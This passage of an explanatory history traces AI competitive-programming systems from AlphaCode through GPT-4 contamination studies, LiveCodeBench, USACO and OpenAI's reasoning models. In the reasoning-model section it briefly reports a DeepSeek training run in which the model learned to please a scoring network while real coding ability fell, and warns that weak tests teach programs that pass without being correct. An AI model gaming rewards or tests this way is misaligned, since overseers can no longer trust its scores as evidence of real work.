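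DeepMind estimated AlphaCode's rating by applying the Codeforces formula to the ten results in order, and got 1238, which was higher than the ratings of 72 percent of users who had entered at least one contest in the previous six months. AlphaCode could trail most contestants and still outrank most users because, according to DeepMind, stronger contestants compete more often. Someone who enters every week appears in all ten standings but counts only once as a user. In the March 2024 count, which left out occasional contestants, only 55 percent were below 1200.

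Two of DeepMind's choices also affected the result. Some problems accept several correct outputs, and their printed example may show an unusual one. For these, DeepMind filtered candidates against the output that most human solutions gave, which no contestant could have known during the contest. This affected about five of the 23 problems that AlphaCode solved in at least one run. DeepMind's assumption about AlphaCode's speed mattered more. With no time penalty, 48.4 percent of contestants would have finished ahead of AlphaCode, and with the largest possible penalty, 77.2 percent. Nobody outside DeepMind could repeat the test. *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (2022) reported that, as of August 2022, DeepMind was still the only source of figures on AlphaCode's performance.

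### 10@k and what more samples bought

Submitting to Codeforces is slow and the results are noisy, so DeepMind made most of its comparisons on CodeContests using 10@k, the share of problems solved when the system generates k programs and submits at most ten. Unlike pass@k, this measure requires a correct program to be among those submitted. The table gives 10@k for the 41-billion-parameter model with clustering.

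| Programs per problem (k) | Validation problems solved | Test problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21.0% | 16.4% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| 100,000 | 31.8% | 29.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 34.2% | – |

The growth is roughly log-linear, so each tenfold increase in k adds a similar number of percentage points. On the validation problems, the average gain was 4.4 points. At that rate, solving half of them would take about four billion programs per problem, and the last tenfold increase added only 2.4 points. Larger models gained more from each tenfold increase, so improving the model was more promising than generating more programs.

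### False positives before and after extra tests

These percentages depend on the tests, and Codeforces shows only the beginning of long tests, so the tests DeepMind could collect were weak. To strengthen them, the team made new inputs by slightly changing existing ones, for example by adding one to a number or swapping letters in a string. It ran 30 correct human solutions on each new input and kept the input only if all 30 gave the same output. The team also dropped validation and test problems that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all had the same output.

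To measure the effect, DeepMind took 50 problems that its one-billion-parameter model had apparently solved and checked one accepted program for each by hand. It did the same for two older benchmarks.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Accepted but wrong | Accepted but wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | – |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
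| CodeContests, with added tests | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

The 4 percent is two programs out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be from under 1 to about 14 percent. Even 14 percent would be a large improvement on the original tests.

Slow programs remained a serious problem. If 46 percent of the best system's accepted programs were also wrong or too slow, its solve rate would fall from 34.2 percent to about 18 percent on a real judge. This correction is rough because another of the ten submissions might have been fast enough. The scores by difficulty also look suspicious. At 100,000 programs per problem, the largest model seemed to solve 32 percent of validation problems rated 3200 or more, but only 8 percent of those rated 2400 to 2700. DeepMind attributed this to slow programs passing the tests and to the small number of problems, with only eight in the top group. The model solved none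 of the test-set problems rated 3200 or more. The contest results are better evidence because Codeforces ran its full tests.

### Search or problem solving

In *A short comment on AlphaCode*, the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) called the system an astonishing accomplishment but compared its method to monkeys typing *Hamlet*. He wrote that AlphaCode had trained the monkeys remarkably well but still needed a lot of them.

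One argument was that the number of samples needed probably grows exponentially with the length of the program. If a 20-line program takes a million samples, a 200-line program might take a million to the tenth power, or 10⁶⁰. This assumes that every further 20 lines are as hard to get right as the first 20, and that the model never improves. But models soon improved. AlphaCode 2 needed about one ten-thousandth as many samples as AlphaCode to reach the same success rate, and the reasoning models of late 2024 solved harder problems with far less elaborate sampling.

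Davis also concluded that AlphaCode needed the examples in the problem statement. He estimated that its success rate would fall by a factor of about 100 if contests stopped printing them, while human contestants would mostly manage without them. DeepMind's figures support him, since only about 1% of AlphaCode's programs passed the examples, and programs picked without this filter rarely solved a problem.

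But the model used the meaning of the problem statement to write its candidates, rather than just recognizing a type of problem. DeepMind reworded some problems and measured what share of the one-billion-parameter model's programs were correct. In one comparison, the share was 17.1 percent with the original wording and 19.4 percent with a longer version, and it fell to 0.1 percent when the statement asked for the opposite.

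Another of these experiments suggests that the model could usually write a program once given the idea behind it, but often failed to find the idea itself. In *Mocha and Math*, a girl repeatedly combines numbers in a sequence to make the largest one as small as possible. The contestant has to realize that the answer is the bitwise AND of all the numbers, a basic operation on their binary digits. With the original story, 12 percent of the model's programs were correct. When DeepMind replaced the story with one sentence that asked for the AND directly, 55 percent were. Sampling many programs made up for this weakness on easier problems, where a guess has a reasonable chance of being right.

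Another concern was that AlphaCode might be copying solutions from its training data. All the training data in CodeContests was online by 14 July 2021, and every validation and test problem appeared later. To check that this separation worked, DeepMind tried one existing solution from each training problem on the validation problems, and none solved any of them. When the team split the problems at random instead of by date, the same method solved 4.1 percent of the validation problems.

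DeepMind also looked for long passages that AlphaCode's correct programs shared with the training data. Fewer than 1 percent of the programs shared a passage of more than 600 characters with CodeContests, compared with about 3 percent of human solutions. The shared passages were mostly routine code for reading input. DeepMind examined 50 programs more closely and found no copied core logic. These checks make wholesale copying very unlikely. They would not catch a program that reuses a known method with different variable names, but human contestants routinely reuse known methods too.

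### What contestants wrote in 2022

DeepMind's announcement, *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022), quotes Mike Mirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces. He had been skeptical because even simple contest problems often require inventing an algorithm, which he considered the hardest part. He said the results exceeded his expectations and compared AlphaCode to "a promising new competitor". Companies choose favorable quotes for announcements, but his description fits AlphaCode's rating of 1238 well.

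Ordinary contestants were harsher. In a Codeforces thread that the user Una_Shem started the same day, the top reply was "AI is such a noob". Other users read AlphaCode's public submissions, and one looked at its attempts on problems rated above 2000. One program hardcoded the answers to small cases and did something random for everything else. A second seemed to compute nothing relevant and happened to pass the first example. A third followed the statement literally and was correct but too slow. Another user attributed the useless programs to the filter, since when no candidate solves a problem, the only ones that pass it are those that match the examples by accident or print the expected output directly.

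Commenters in the thread also corrected one of their criticisms. AlphaCode's program for *Backspace* repeatedly removes the first item of a list, which makes the computer shift all the other items each time, so one commenter concluded that it must be too slow. Then someone noticed that the code had passed within the time limit when Benq, one of the site's top contestants, resubmitted it, because Python shifts lists very quickly.

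In one of the more popular replies, a commenter seriously doubted that an AI would consistently solve much harder problems within about 20 years. Another was sure that no AI would beat tourist this century. A minority pointed out that people had been just as confident before AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. An AI system outscored every human finalist at a top contest less than four and a half years after these comments.

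### AlphaCode 2

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a system with the same basic steps as AlphaCode. The main change was the base model, Gemini Pro, a general language model that Google released the same month. Google DeepMind fine-tuned it on a larger version of CodeContests, with about 15,000 problems and 30 million human-written programs, and then on a smaller, higher-quality dataset. The team varied the training settings to produce a family of models, each of which wrote an equal share of the candidate programs.

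The other new part was a scoring model, a second copy of Gemini Pro trained to estimate the probability that a program is correct. AlphaCode had no way to rank the programs within a cluster, whereas AlphaCode 2 submits the one with the highest score.

| | AlphaCode | AlphaCode 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | DeepMind's own, up to 41 billion parameters | Gemini Pro |
| Programs per problem | up to a million, in Python and C++ | up to a million, in C++ |
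| Share that passes the examples | under 1% | about 5% |
| Choice within a cluster | no ranking | highest score from the scoring model |
| Submissions | at most 10 | at most 10 |

Google DeepMind tested AlphaCode 2 on 77 problems from 12 past Codeforces contests, each with more than 8,000 participants. AlphaCode 2 solved 43 percent of the problems, while the original AlphaCode solved 25 percent. The team estimated that AlphaCode 2 did better than 85 percent of contestants on average, compared with 46 percent for AlphaCode. In its two best contests, AlphaCode 2 outperformed more than 99.5 percent of contestants.

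AlphaCode 2 needed about 100 programs per problem to match the success rate the original AlphaCode reached with a million, making it about 10,000 times more sample efficient. Most of this gain probably came from the base model, since the sampling and clustering had changed little. Google DeepMind expected the larger Gemini Ultra to do better still. The share of problems solved still rose only roughly log-linearly with the number of programs, and the team described the system as too costly to run at scale and heavily dependent on filtering out bad programs. When people specified extra properties that a correct program must have, the system passed the 90th percentile.

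AlphaCode 2 also improved on dynamic programming problems. Dynamic programming builds the answer to a large problem from the answers to smaller ones, as the fast program for *Maximum Subarray Sum* does. With 10,000 programs generated per problem, the original AlphaCode's largest model solved only 8.8 percent of validation problems tagged "dynamic programming", compared with 25.0 percent of those tagged "greedy". TechCrunch reported that Rémi Leblond, one of the project's leads, said AlphaCode 2 was capable of dynamic programming. Google demonstrated it on a dynamic programming problem called *The Maximum Prefix*, rated 3200.

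### Contestants reconstruct the evaluation

The technical report does not list the contests or the results for each problem. The Codeforces user Chilli found the accounts that AlphaCode 2 had used and worked out the results from their submissions. Chilli picked one full run from October 2023, noted which problems it solved and after how many wrong attempts, and looked up the human rating corresponding to each score. Across 11 of the 12 contests, this run solved 43 percent of the problems, matching the report's headline figure.

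Chilli calculated a rating of 1630 for AlphaCode 2, about 400 points above the original AlphaCode and near the bottom of the Expert band. Google DeepMind had placed the system between Expert and Candidate Master. Both estimates can follow from the same results because all but one of the contests were Div. 2 rounds, which are not aimed at the strongest contestants. A system can therefore beat 85 percent of the entrants without outranking 85 percent of the site's strong regulars.

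AlphaCode 2's speed also helped its rating. In one round it performed at a rating of 2196, but people with ratings as low as 1640 had solved the same problems and taken longer. Chilli thought it fair in a sense to let a machine benefit from being fast. Apart from *The Maximum Prefix*, AlphaCode 2 solved only four problems rated above 1600, the hardest rated 2200. It failed to solve a problem rated only 1200 in every run, despite many attempts. Chilli guessed that the problem's examples were too uninformative for the filter to work, the weakness Davis had described in 2022.

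Chilli also questioned the choice of contests. The tests took place in October and November, but the latest contest was from June, and the team had skipped at least one in between. Codeforces had declared one of the 12 contests unrated while it was running, which probably led many people to stop competing and made the remaining field unrepresentative. None of this shows that anyone picked favorable contests, but the original AlphaCode's test followed a clearer rule by covering every large contest in a four-week period.

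The most heated argument was about *The Maximum Prefix*, a problem rated 3200 that AlphaCode 2 solved, yet it struggled with one rated 1200. Contestants compared its accepted programs with the official solution, which had been online for months, and found almost the same structure and some of the same variable names. Several concluded that the solution had been in the training data. The AlphaCode 2 team replied that it had taken great care to prevent this, that the problem was a textbook case of dynamic programming, and that its example was so thorough that a program that passed it was almost certainly correct. The team added that AlphaCode 2 solved nearly all the problems it had trained on, a far higher share than in any of the test contests.

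That last point is good evidence that most of the test problems had not leaked, but one could still have. Gemini Pro was trained on a huge amount of text before the team fine-tuned it, and the technical report does not explain how anyone checked that text for contest solutions. Chilli and many others asked the team to enter AlphaCode 2 in a live contest instead.

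## 2023–2024: GPT-4, LeetCode and memorised problems

Contestants suspected that AlphaCode 2 had seen the solution to one hard problem in training. GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model released in March 2023, raised the same suspicion about whole sets of old problems. It solved most easy LeetCode problems but did very badly in recent Codeforces contests, and it solved problems from before its training cutoff far more often than later ones. Researchers responded by building benchmarks that record when each problem first appeared.

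### Two sites, two pictures of GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives results for both sites, next to those of the earlier GPT-3.5.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| LeetCode, easy | 12 of 41 (29%) | 31 of 41 (76%) |
| LeetCode, medium | 8 of 80 (10%) | 21 of 80 (26%) |
| LeetCode, hard | 0 of 45 (0%) | 3 of 45 (7%) |
| Codeforces rating | 260 | 392 |

Both Codeforces ratings are below the 5th percentile. GPT-4's rating is more than 800 points below AlphaCode's 1238, but AlphaCode chose its submissions from up to a million programs, while GPT-4 had ten attempts at each problem.

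GPT-4's rating of 392 is an average that depends partly on how OpenAI calculated it. GPT-4 attempted ten recent contests with about six problems each, and OpenAI simulated each contest 100 times. For each simulation, OpenAI repeated the Elo update, as if the model kept getting the same result, until the rating settled. GPT-4 solved nothing in about half of the simulations, which gave it a rating of zero. The other half must have averaged about 800, which is typical of a beginner, and its best contest gave about 1300.

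By the formula in the first section, a contestant rated 392 has about a 9 percent chance of solving a problem rated 800, the lowest difficulty on Codeforces. GPT-4 nevertheless solved three quarters of the easy LeetCode problems. Much of this gap comes from differences between the two sites' problems. For *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected problems from both sites and found the Codeforces ones considerably harder, even though they took them only from Div. 3 and Div. 4 rounds. LeetCode also supplies starter code, so the contestant only has to fill in a function.

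Differences in scoring widen the gap between GPT-4's LeetCode and Codeforces results. A count of solved problems gives full credit for every easy one. In a Codeforces round, most other contestants solve the easy problems too, so a model that solves only those finishes near the bottom. GPT-4's LeetCode results also look strong only at the easy level. Overall, it solved 55 of the 166 problems, or a third.

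Memorization is another possible reason, because the Codeforces contests were recent and some of the LeetCode problems may not have been. OpenAI checked for overlap by searching the training data for three random 50-character pieces of each exam question. According to The Kaitchup's *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4*, the LeetCode questions were among those for which the search found no overlap. This is weak evidence against memorization, because the search could miss a copy of a problem with different names and numbers. It could also miss a file that contains only a solution, which is the most useful thing for a model to have memorized.

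### Before and after September 2021

The programmer Horace He tested GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, on easy Codeforces problems. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. If a problem's age had made no difference, the chance of all ten successes falling on the older problems would have been about 1 in 185,000. Luck is therefore very unlikely to explain the result, but such a small test cannot rule out that the newer problems were harder.

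The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reported He's result in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* and ran their own test on problems from 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September but solved none from after 12 September. The site's problems can't plausibly have become that much harder within a week.

Narayanan and Kapoor also gave GPT-4 only the title of a Codeforces problem. It replied with a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, though the round number was off by one. GPT-4 had no internet access, so it must have learned this in training. The sudden fall in September is better evidence that GPT-4 remembered solutions, or enough of them to fill in the rest, because the link shows only that it knew roughly where the problem had appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that these findings do not affect the rating of 392,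 because OpenAI had based it on recent contests.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators*, made the same comparison more systematically. They gave GPT-4 Codeforces problems without worked examples and sorted the results by the problems' release date and difficulty. The success rate dropped sharply after September 2021 in every difficulty band. Further training, prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and simplified problem statements did not reliably restore it.

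*Comparing large language models and human programmers for generating programming code* (2024) found a similar pattern on LeetCode, where GPT-4 had five attempts at each of 100 tasks. It solved every task published before September 2021 and significantly fewer of the later ones. When given the same prompt each time, it solved 86 percent of easy tasks, 58 percent of medium tasks and 15 percent of hard tasks. With feedback between attempts, it solved all the easy tasks, 86 percent of the medium ones and about a third of the hard ones. These rates are much higher than OpenAI's, and the extra attempts and feedback probably explain a good part of the difference.

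### Whether newer problems were harder

If contest problems get harder every year, a model would do worse on new ones without having memorized anything. Huang and colleagues partly guarded against this by using difficulty bands. Codeforces calculates a problem's difficulty from the results of contestants with known ratings, so a problem rated 1000 in 2022 should be roughly as hard as one rated 1000 in 2020. If contestants as a group improve, the same rating will correspond to a harder problem, but this drift takes years, so it would not explain why GPT-4's results fell within weeks.

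*Unmasking the giant* (2023) allows another check by comparing GPT-4 with people on the same coding problems, divided into a "train" set and a "test" set. These labels presumably separate problems that the model could have seen in training from later ones. The table gives percentage success rates on data structure problems.

| Level | GPT-4, train | GPT-4, test | Humans, train | Humans, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
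| Easy | 81.8 | 66.7 | 68.0 | 55.6 |
| Medium | 64.0 | 35.1 | 54.5 | 45.7 |
| Hard | 49.0 | 10.3 | 46.6 | 40.3 |

Human rates are 14 to 18 percent lower on the test set than on the train set, in relative terms, so the test problems were probably somewhat harder. GPT-4's rate fell by about the same proportion on easy problems, which difficulty alone could explain. It fell by 45 percent on medium problems and 79 percent on hard ones, far more than the human rates did. The samples were probably small (GPT-4's two rates on hard problems match 25 of 51 and 3 of 29), but a drop of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

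The table does not reliably show whether GPT-4 was better than people. The human rate of 40 percent on hard problems appears to be the share of submissions that a site accepted, and people rarely submit solutions to problems they have no idea how to solve. The human columns are mainly useful for comparing the two sets with each other.

### LiveCodeBench

Jain and colleagues designed LiveCodeBench to make such comparisons routine. Every problem is labelled with its contest date, and an evaluator counts only problems published after a model's training data ends. If the developer does not disclose when the training data ends, the evaluator uses the model's release date. The score is pass@1, estimated from ten programs per problem.

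The first version of LiveCodeBench had 511 problems from contests between May 2023 and May 2024: 267 from AtCoder, 235 from LeetCode and only nine from Codeforces. Jain and colleagues kept the problems fairly easy because nearly every model of the time scored close to zero on hard ones, which made it impossible to tell the models apart. They took only beginner contests from AtCoder and only problems rated up to 1300 from Codeforces. A model could therefore get a perfect score on LiveCodeBench and still have a modest Codeforces rating.

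The tests have limits too. LeetCode keeps its tests secret, so Jain and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, write programs that generate inputs. The first version of the benchmark averaged 17 tests per problem. They also left out problems that accept more than one correct output.

The dated problems provide the strongest evidence against the idea that newer problems were just harder. If they were, all models should get worse in the same months. On LeetCode problems, different models got worse at different times, each close to the end of its own training data:

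| Model | Training data ends | Scores fall on LeetCode problems published |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder (33 billion parameters) | August 2023 | after August 2023 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | after October 2023 |
| Codestral | January 2024 | after January 2024 |

The score of DeepSeek Coder's base version, an open model from China, fell from about 60 percent on problems from May 2023 to about zero on those from September. Monthly scores are noisy, since each month has around 18 LeetCode problems, but the fall is too large to be noise. The score of Codestral, from the French company Mistral, fell less, from 36.5 to 28.3 percent. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable change over the same months.

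The falls occurred almost entirely on LeetCode problems, while scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly steady. This is likely because LeetCode solutions are widely available online, since so many people use the site to prepare for interviews. Contamination therefore varies by site, and a model's score on old LeetCode problems is among the least trustworthy.

For their main comparison, Jain and colleagues used the 349 problems published since September 2023.

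| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average of the levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 88.3 | 33.2 | 4.2 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 85.3 | 33.0 | 5.1 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 78.4 | 21.2 | 2.3 | 33.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78.8 | 16.3 | 3.2 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 60.7 | 15.8 | 1.4 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 56.8 | 10.8 | 0.1 | 22.6 |
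| DeepSeek Coder (33 billion parameters) | 55.6 | 9.0 | 0.7 | 21.8 |

GPT-4's results here are close to the 76, 26 and 7 percent that OpenAI reported for LeetCode. This suggests that memorization did not inflate OpenAI's figures by much, though the two sets of problems are not the same. GPT-4o had a small advantage in this table because the problems from September and October 2023 are older than its training cutoff.

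LiveCodeBench also showed that some models had become good mainly at HumanEval, the short function-writing test from the Codex paper. The smallest DeepSeek Coder solved about 60 percent of an extended version of HumanEval but only about a quarter of the easy LiveCodeBench problems. Most models with such gaps were fine-tuned open models. Commercial models tended to do about equally well on both tests.

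In another test, a model that failed a problem received the error or a failed test and could then try to repair its program. GPT-4o's average rose from 41.9 to 49.1 percent, and its score on medium problems rose from 33.2 to 46.4 percent. Codeforces contestants do not see the hidden tests they fail during a round, so these figures measure debugging with feedback rather than contest performance.

### LiveCodeBench in 2026

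By September 2026 the leading models scored more than twice as high as GPT-4o on *LiveCodeBench* (2026), a leaderboard kept by the model-testing company Vals AI. On 1 September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first with 90.5 percent, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 89.8 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash with 89.5 percent. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o had 43.4 percent, and o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, had 50.3 percent.

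Vals AI has since archived the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs it on new models. Its top twenty models are within 3.8 points of one another. The benchmark has just over a thousand problems, which gives each score a standard error of about one point, so the differences between many neighboring ranks are not meaningful. Newer models don't reliably score higher. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from 2026, scored 82.6 percent, below the 86.6 percent of the company's small GPT-5 Mini, from 2025.

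Stanford AIMS Lab's *LiveCodeBench* page, part of a database of benchmarks, nevertheless lists the benchmark's saturation status as "No". Both verdicts are defensible. The benchmark still distinguishes weak models from strong ones, since scores on the Vals AI leaderboard range from 10 to 91 percent, but it can no longer be used to rank the best models. That requires harder problems, such as those in LiveCodeBench Pro, a separate benchmark despite its name.

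LiveCodeBench has also lost most of its protection against memorisation for the newest models. Its latest version has problems from May 2023 to 2025, and models released in 2026 have probably trained on data from much or all of that period. Their scores may again partly reflect memorised solutions, and the set would need newer problems to check for this.

LiveCodeBench remains a common benchmark in research. In *Multi-LCB*, Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026) describe it as widely adopted and extend it to other programming languages, because the original accepts only Python.

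### The USACO benchmark: retrieval, reflection and hints

Controlling for memorization did not explain why GPT-4 failed at harder problems. Shi, Tang and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?*, using 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), a contest for school students with bronze, silver, gold and platinum divisions. Unlike typical interview questions, these problems can rarely be solved by directly applying a well-known algorithm. Each has 10 to 17 hidden tests and an official explanation of the solution.

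A November 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 8.7 percent of the problems on the first try, while GPT-3.5 solved 0.6 percent. Shi and colleagues estimated from past contest results that humans solved 35.8 percent on average. GPT-4 solved 19.1 percent of the bronze problems, 3.1 percent of the silver, 0.2 percent of the gold and none of the platinum. About 38 percent of its programs ran out of time, so many of its failures came from methods that were too slow.

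No model solved any of the 36 problems published after the models' training cutoffs. This is weaker evidence of contamination than the Codeforces results. If GPT-4 had kept its 8.7 percent success rate, it would have had about a 4 percent chance of solving none of them. Shi and colleagues pointed out that USACO problems are known to get harder every year, and a modest increase in difficulty would make a score of zero quite likely.

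Shi and colleagues then tried to help the model in three ways. With "reflection", GPT-4 ran its program on the examples in the problem statement, wrote down what had gone wrong, and tried again, up to three times. With "semantic retrieval", it received a chapter from a textbook on contest algorithms. With "episodic retrieval", it received two similar USACO problems with their solutions. A search program found this material using the problem statement and a first draft of GPT-4's solution, which often revealed the kind of algorithm involved.

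| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| First try | 0.6% | 8.7% |
| Textbook chapter | 2.0% | 10.3% |
| Reflection | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| Similar problems | 5.5% | 14.3% |
| Similar problems and reflection | 8.8% | 20.2% |
| All three | 7.5% | 18.1% |

Providing similar solved problems helped both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For example, GPT-4's first program for *Milk Routing*, a silver problem about shortest paths, had several small bugs. Given a solved problem that uses the same algorithm, it reused the structure of that code and got the answer right. Reflection helped GPT-4 but hardly helped GPT-3.5, which seems to have been too weak to learn much from its own errors. Adding the textbook chapter to the similar problems brought little further improvement, perhaps because it made the prompt very long.

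Shi and colleagues removed key parts of the retrieved solutions to check whether they were only prompting GPT-4 to recall a memorised answer. The scores fell significantly, so GPT-4 was using the content. Comparing it with a contestant still favours the model, because it could retrieve solutions to every other problem in the benchmark, including problems published after the one it was solving. No method solved a platinum problem.

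In the last experiment, a person who had the official solution tutored the models. Shi and colleagues chose 15 problems, 13 of them bronze, that neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 had solved with any of the methods. The tutor could point out a mistake in general terms, such as a wrong algorithm, but could not write the correction. GPT-4 had three attempts at each problem, and in each conversation it could produce up to five programs and run one of them. It solved 13 of the 15 problems, while GPT-3.5 solved none.

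*The Lost Cow*, one of these problems, shows how little help GPT-4 sometimes needed. Farmer John starts at position x and looks for his cow by walking to x + 1, then x − 2, then x + 4, and so on, doubling the distance from x and changing sides each time. The program must print how far he walks. If he starts at 3 and the cow is at 6, he walks from 3 to 4, back to 1, and then to 6, a total of 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. GPT-4 measured each move from Farmer John's current position instead of from x, so he went from 3 to 4, to 2, and then to 6, a total of 7. Once the tutor told GPT-4 to use the starting position, it wrote a correct program.

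Other hints gave away more. On *Photoshoot*, the tutor asked whether GPT-4 could calculate the number of steps directly from the order of the cows, a large part of the solution. The 13 successes, nearly all at the easiest level, therefore don't show that GPT-4 was close to solving these problems alone. As with AlphaCode on *Mocha and Math*, GPT-4 could often write the program once it had the right idea, but it needed someone who already knew the solution to notice the mistake.

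## September 2024–February 2025: Reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI began announcing reasoning models. Before answering, these models wrote a long chain of thought in which they planned a solution, looked for errors and started again when an approach failed. They could find many of their own mistakes, whereas GPT-4 had needed a tutor to point them out. The Codeforces ratings that OpenAI reported rose from 808 for GPT-4o to 2724 for its reasoning model o3 by February 2025. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that anyone could download.

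### Rewards from answers that can be checked

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the first of these models. Earlier models could reason step by step when prompted, but OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to do it well. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task, receives a reward that depends on the result, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. In 2022, CodeRL had already learned from test results, but it wrote programs without reasoning first.

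OpenAI described o1's training only in outline, but DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains a similar method in detail. DeepSeek started from a base model with 671 billion parameters, about 37 billion of which are active at a time. The first version, R1-Zero, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without human examples of reasoning. For each training problem, the model wrote 16 answers, each with a chain of thought. A program rewarded answers that were correct, plus those that kept the reasoning separate from the final answer. Code for contest problems counted as correct if it passed a set of tests.

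The method, called GRPO, compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the other answers to the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Training makes the whole answer, including the reasoning, more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose four of the 16 programs pass and get a reward of 1, and the other twelve get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so $A_i$ is +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If only one program passes, its $A_i$ is +3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. To keep training stable, the algorithm limits how far a single update can change the probability of an answer and penalizes the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself.

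Contest problems suit this method because programs can be checked automatically against tests, and contest archives hold problems at every level, including many that a given model solves only sometimes. DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. Since the official tests are mostly secret, it had an older model write programs that generate test inputs. It discarded tests that did not work properly with correct human solutions, then chose tests that exposed known wrong solutions. Weak tests do more damage in training than in a benchmark, because the model learns to write programs with errors that the tests miss.

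DeepSeek also used a less reliable reward, scores from a second neural network, to make its model more helpful in ordinary conversation. During one such run, the scores rose while performance on Codeforces problems fell, because the model was learning to produce whatever answers the network scored highly. DeepSeek therefore used such rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training.

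During training, R1-Zero's answers grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek presents this as reasoning that the model developed by itself. But the base model's training data already contained a lot of worked reasoning from the web, including many answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened patterns the model had already learned.

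### More computation in training and in answering

OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose steadily both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question. Its charts plot accuracy on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam for school students, against computation on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain requires multiplying the computation used. OpenAI published no equivalent charts for programming.

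The AIME scores also show more than one way to use test-time compute. GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the 2024 problems, and o1 solved 74 percent with one long chain of thought per problem. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83 percent, and ranking 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function raised it to 93 percent. Majority voting is harder to apply to programs, because two correct programs rarely contain the same text. OpenAI's IOI entry used AlphaCode's clustering method instead.

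### Three ratings for one model

OpenAI's announcement gave Codeforces ratings for GPT-4o, o1-preview (an early version of o1), o1, and o1-ioi (a version with extra training for the IOI). OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated these ratings and added those in the last three rows of the table. All the ratings come from simulated contests with up to ten submissions per problem.

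| Model and set-up | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11 |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62 |
| o1 | 1673 | 89 |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93 |
| o1-ioi, without programs that fail the examples | 2092 | 96 |
| o1-ioi, with the full selection method | 2214 | 98 |
| o3 (early version) | 2724 | 99.8 |

The o1-ioi rating of 1807 in the announcement and the rating of 2214 in the later paper describe the same model. The lower rating was measured without a method for selecting which programs to submit. Discarding programs that failed the examples in the problem statement raised the rating by 285 points, and the rest of the selection method added 122. The extra training that turned o1 into o1-ioi had added 134 points, less than half the gain from filtering on the examples, which AlphaCode had already done in 2022.

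### o1-ioi at the IOI 2024

OpenAI built o1-ioi by training o1 further with reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, which made it better at writing, running and correcting C++ programs. The IOI's organizers let the system compete in September 2024 under the same conditions as the contestants, including the limit of 50 submissions per task.

The system treated each subtask as a separate problem. It removed everything about the other subtasks from the statement, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. But OpenAI's account of the contest itself puts the number at 10,000 per task, which would make the total several times smaller.

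Next, the system had to select the best programs without access to the hidden tests. The model wrote programs to generate random inputs, and others to check whether an input obeyed the subtask's limits. The system accepted an input if it passed at least 75 percent of these checks. It then ran the candidate programs on 256 of the accepted inputs and clustered the programs by their outputs.

A learned function scored each program, with deductions for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the examples in the problem statement. A cluster's score was the average of its programs' scores, minus a penalty for every submission already made from that cluster. Suppose one cluster averages 0.8, another 0.7, and the penalty is 0.15. The first submission comes from the first cluster. If it fails, that cluster's score drops to 0.65, so the next submission comes from the second. OpenAI tuned the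 weights by simulating this process on tasks from earlier years.

The system took the subtasks in turn, starting with the hardest, and stopped working on each one once it earned full marks there. It could also use a solved subtask to check programs for a harder one that included it. In *Maximum Subarray Sum*, for example, a slow program might earn full marks on a subtask with short lists. Its outputs on short lists are then very probably right, so the system can discard any program for the full problem that gives different outputs for the same lists.

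o1-ioi scored 213 points. The official statistics of the International Olympiad in Informatics put the threshold for a bronze medal at 216.97, so the system missed a medal by about four points. OpenAI placed it in the 49th percentile. This is slightly generous, since 189 of the 362 contestants won medals and therefore scored higher.

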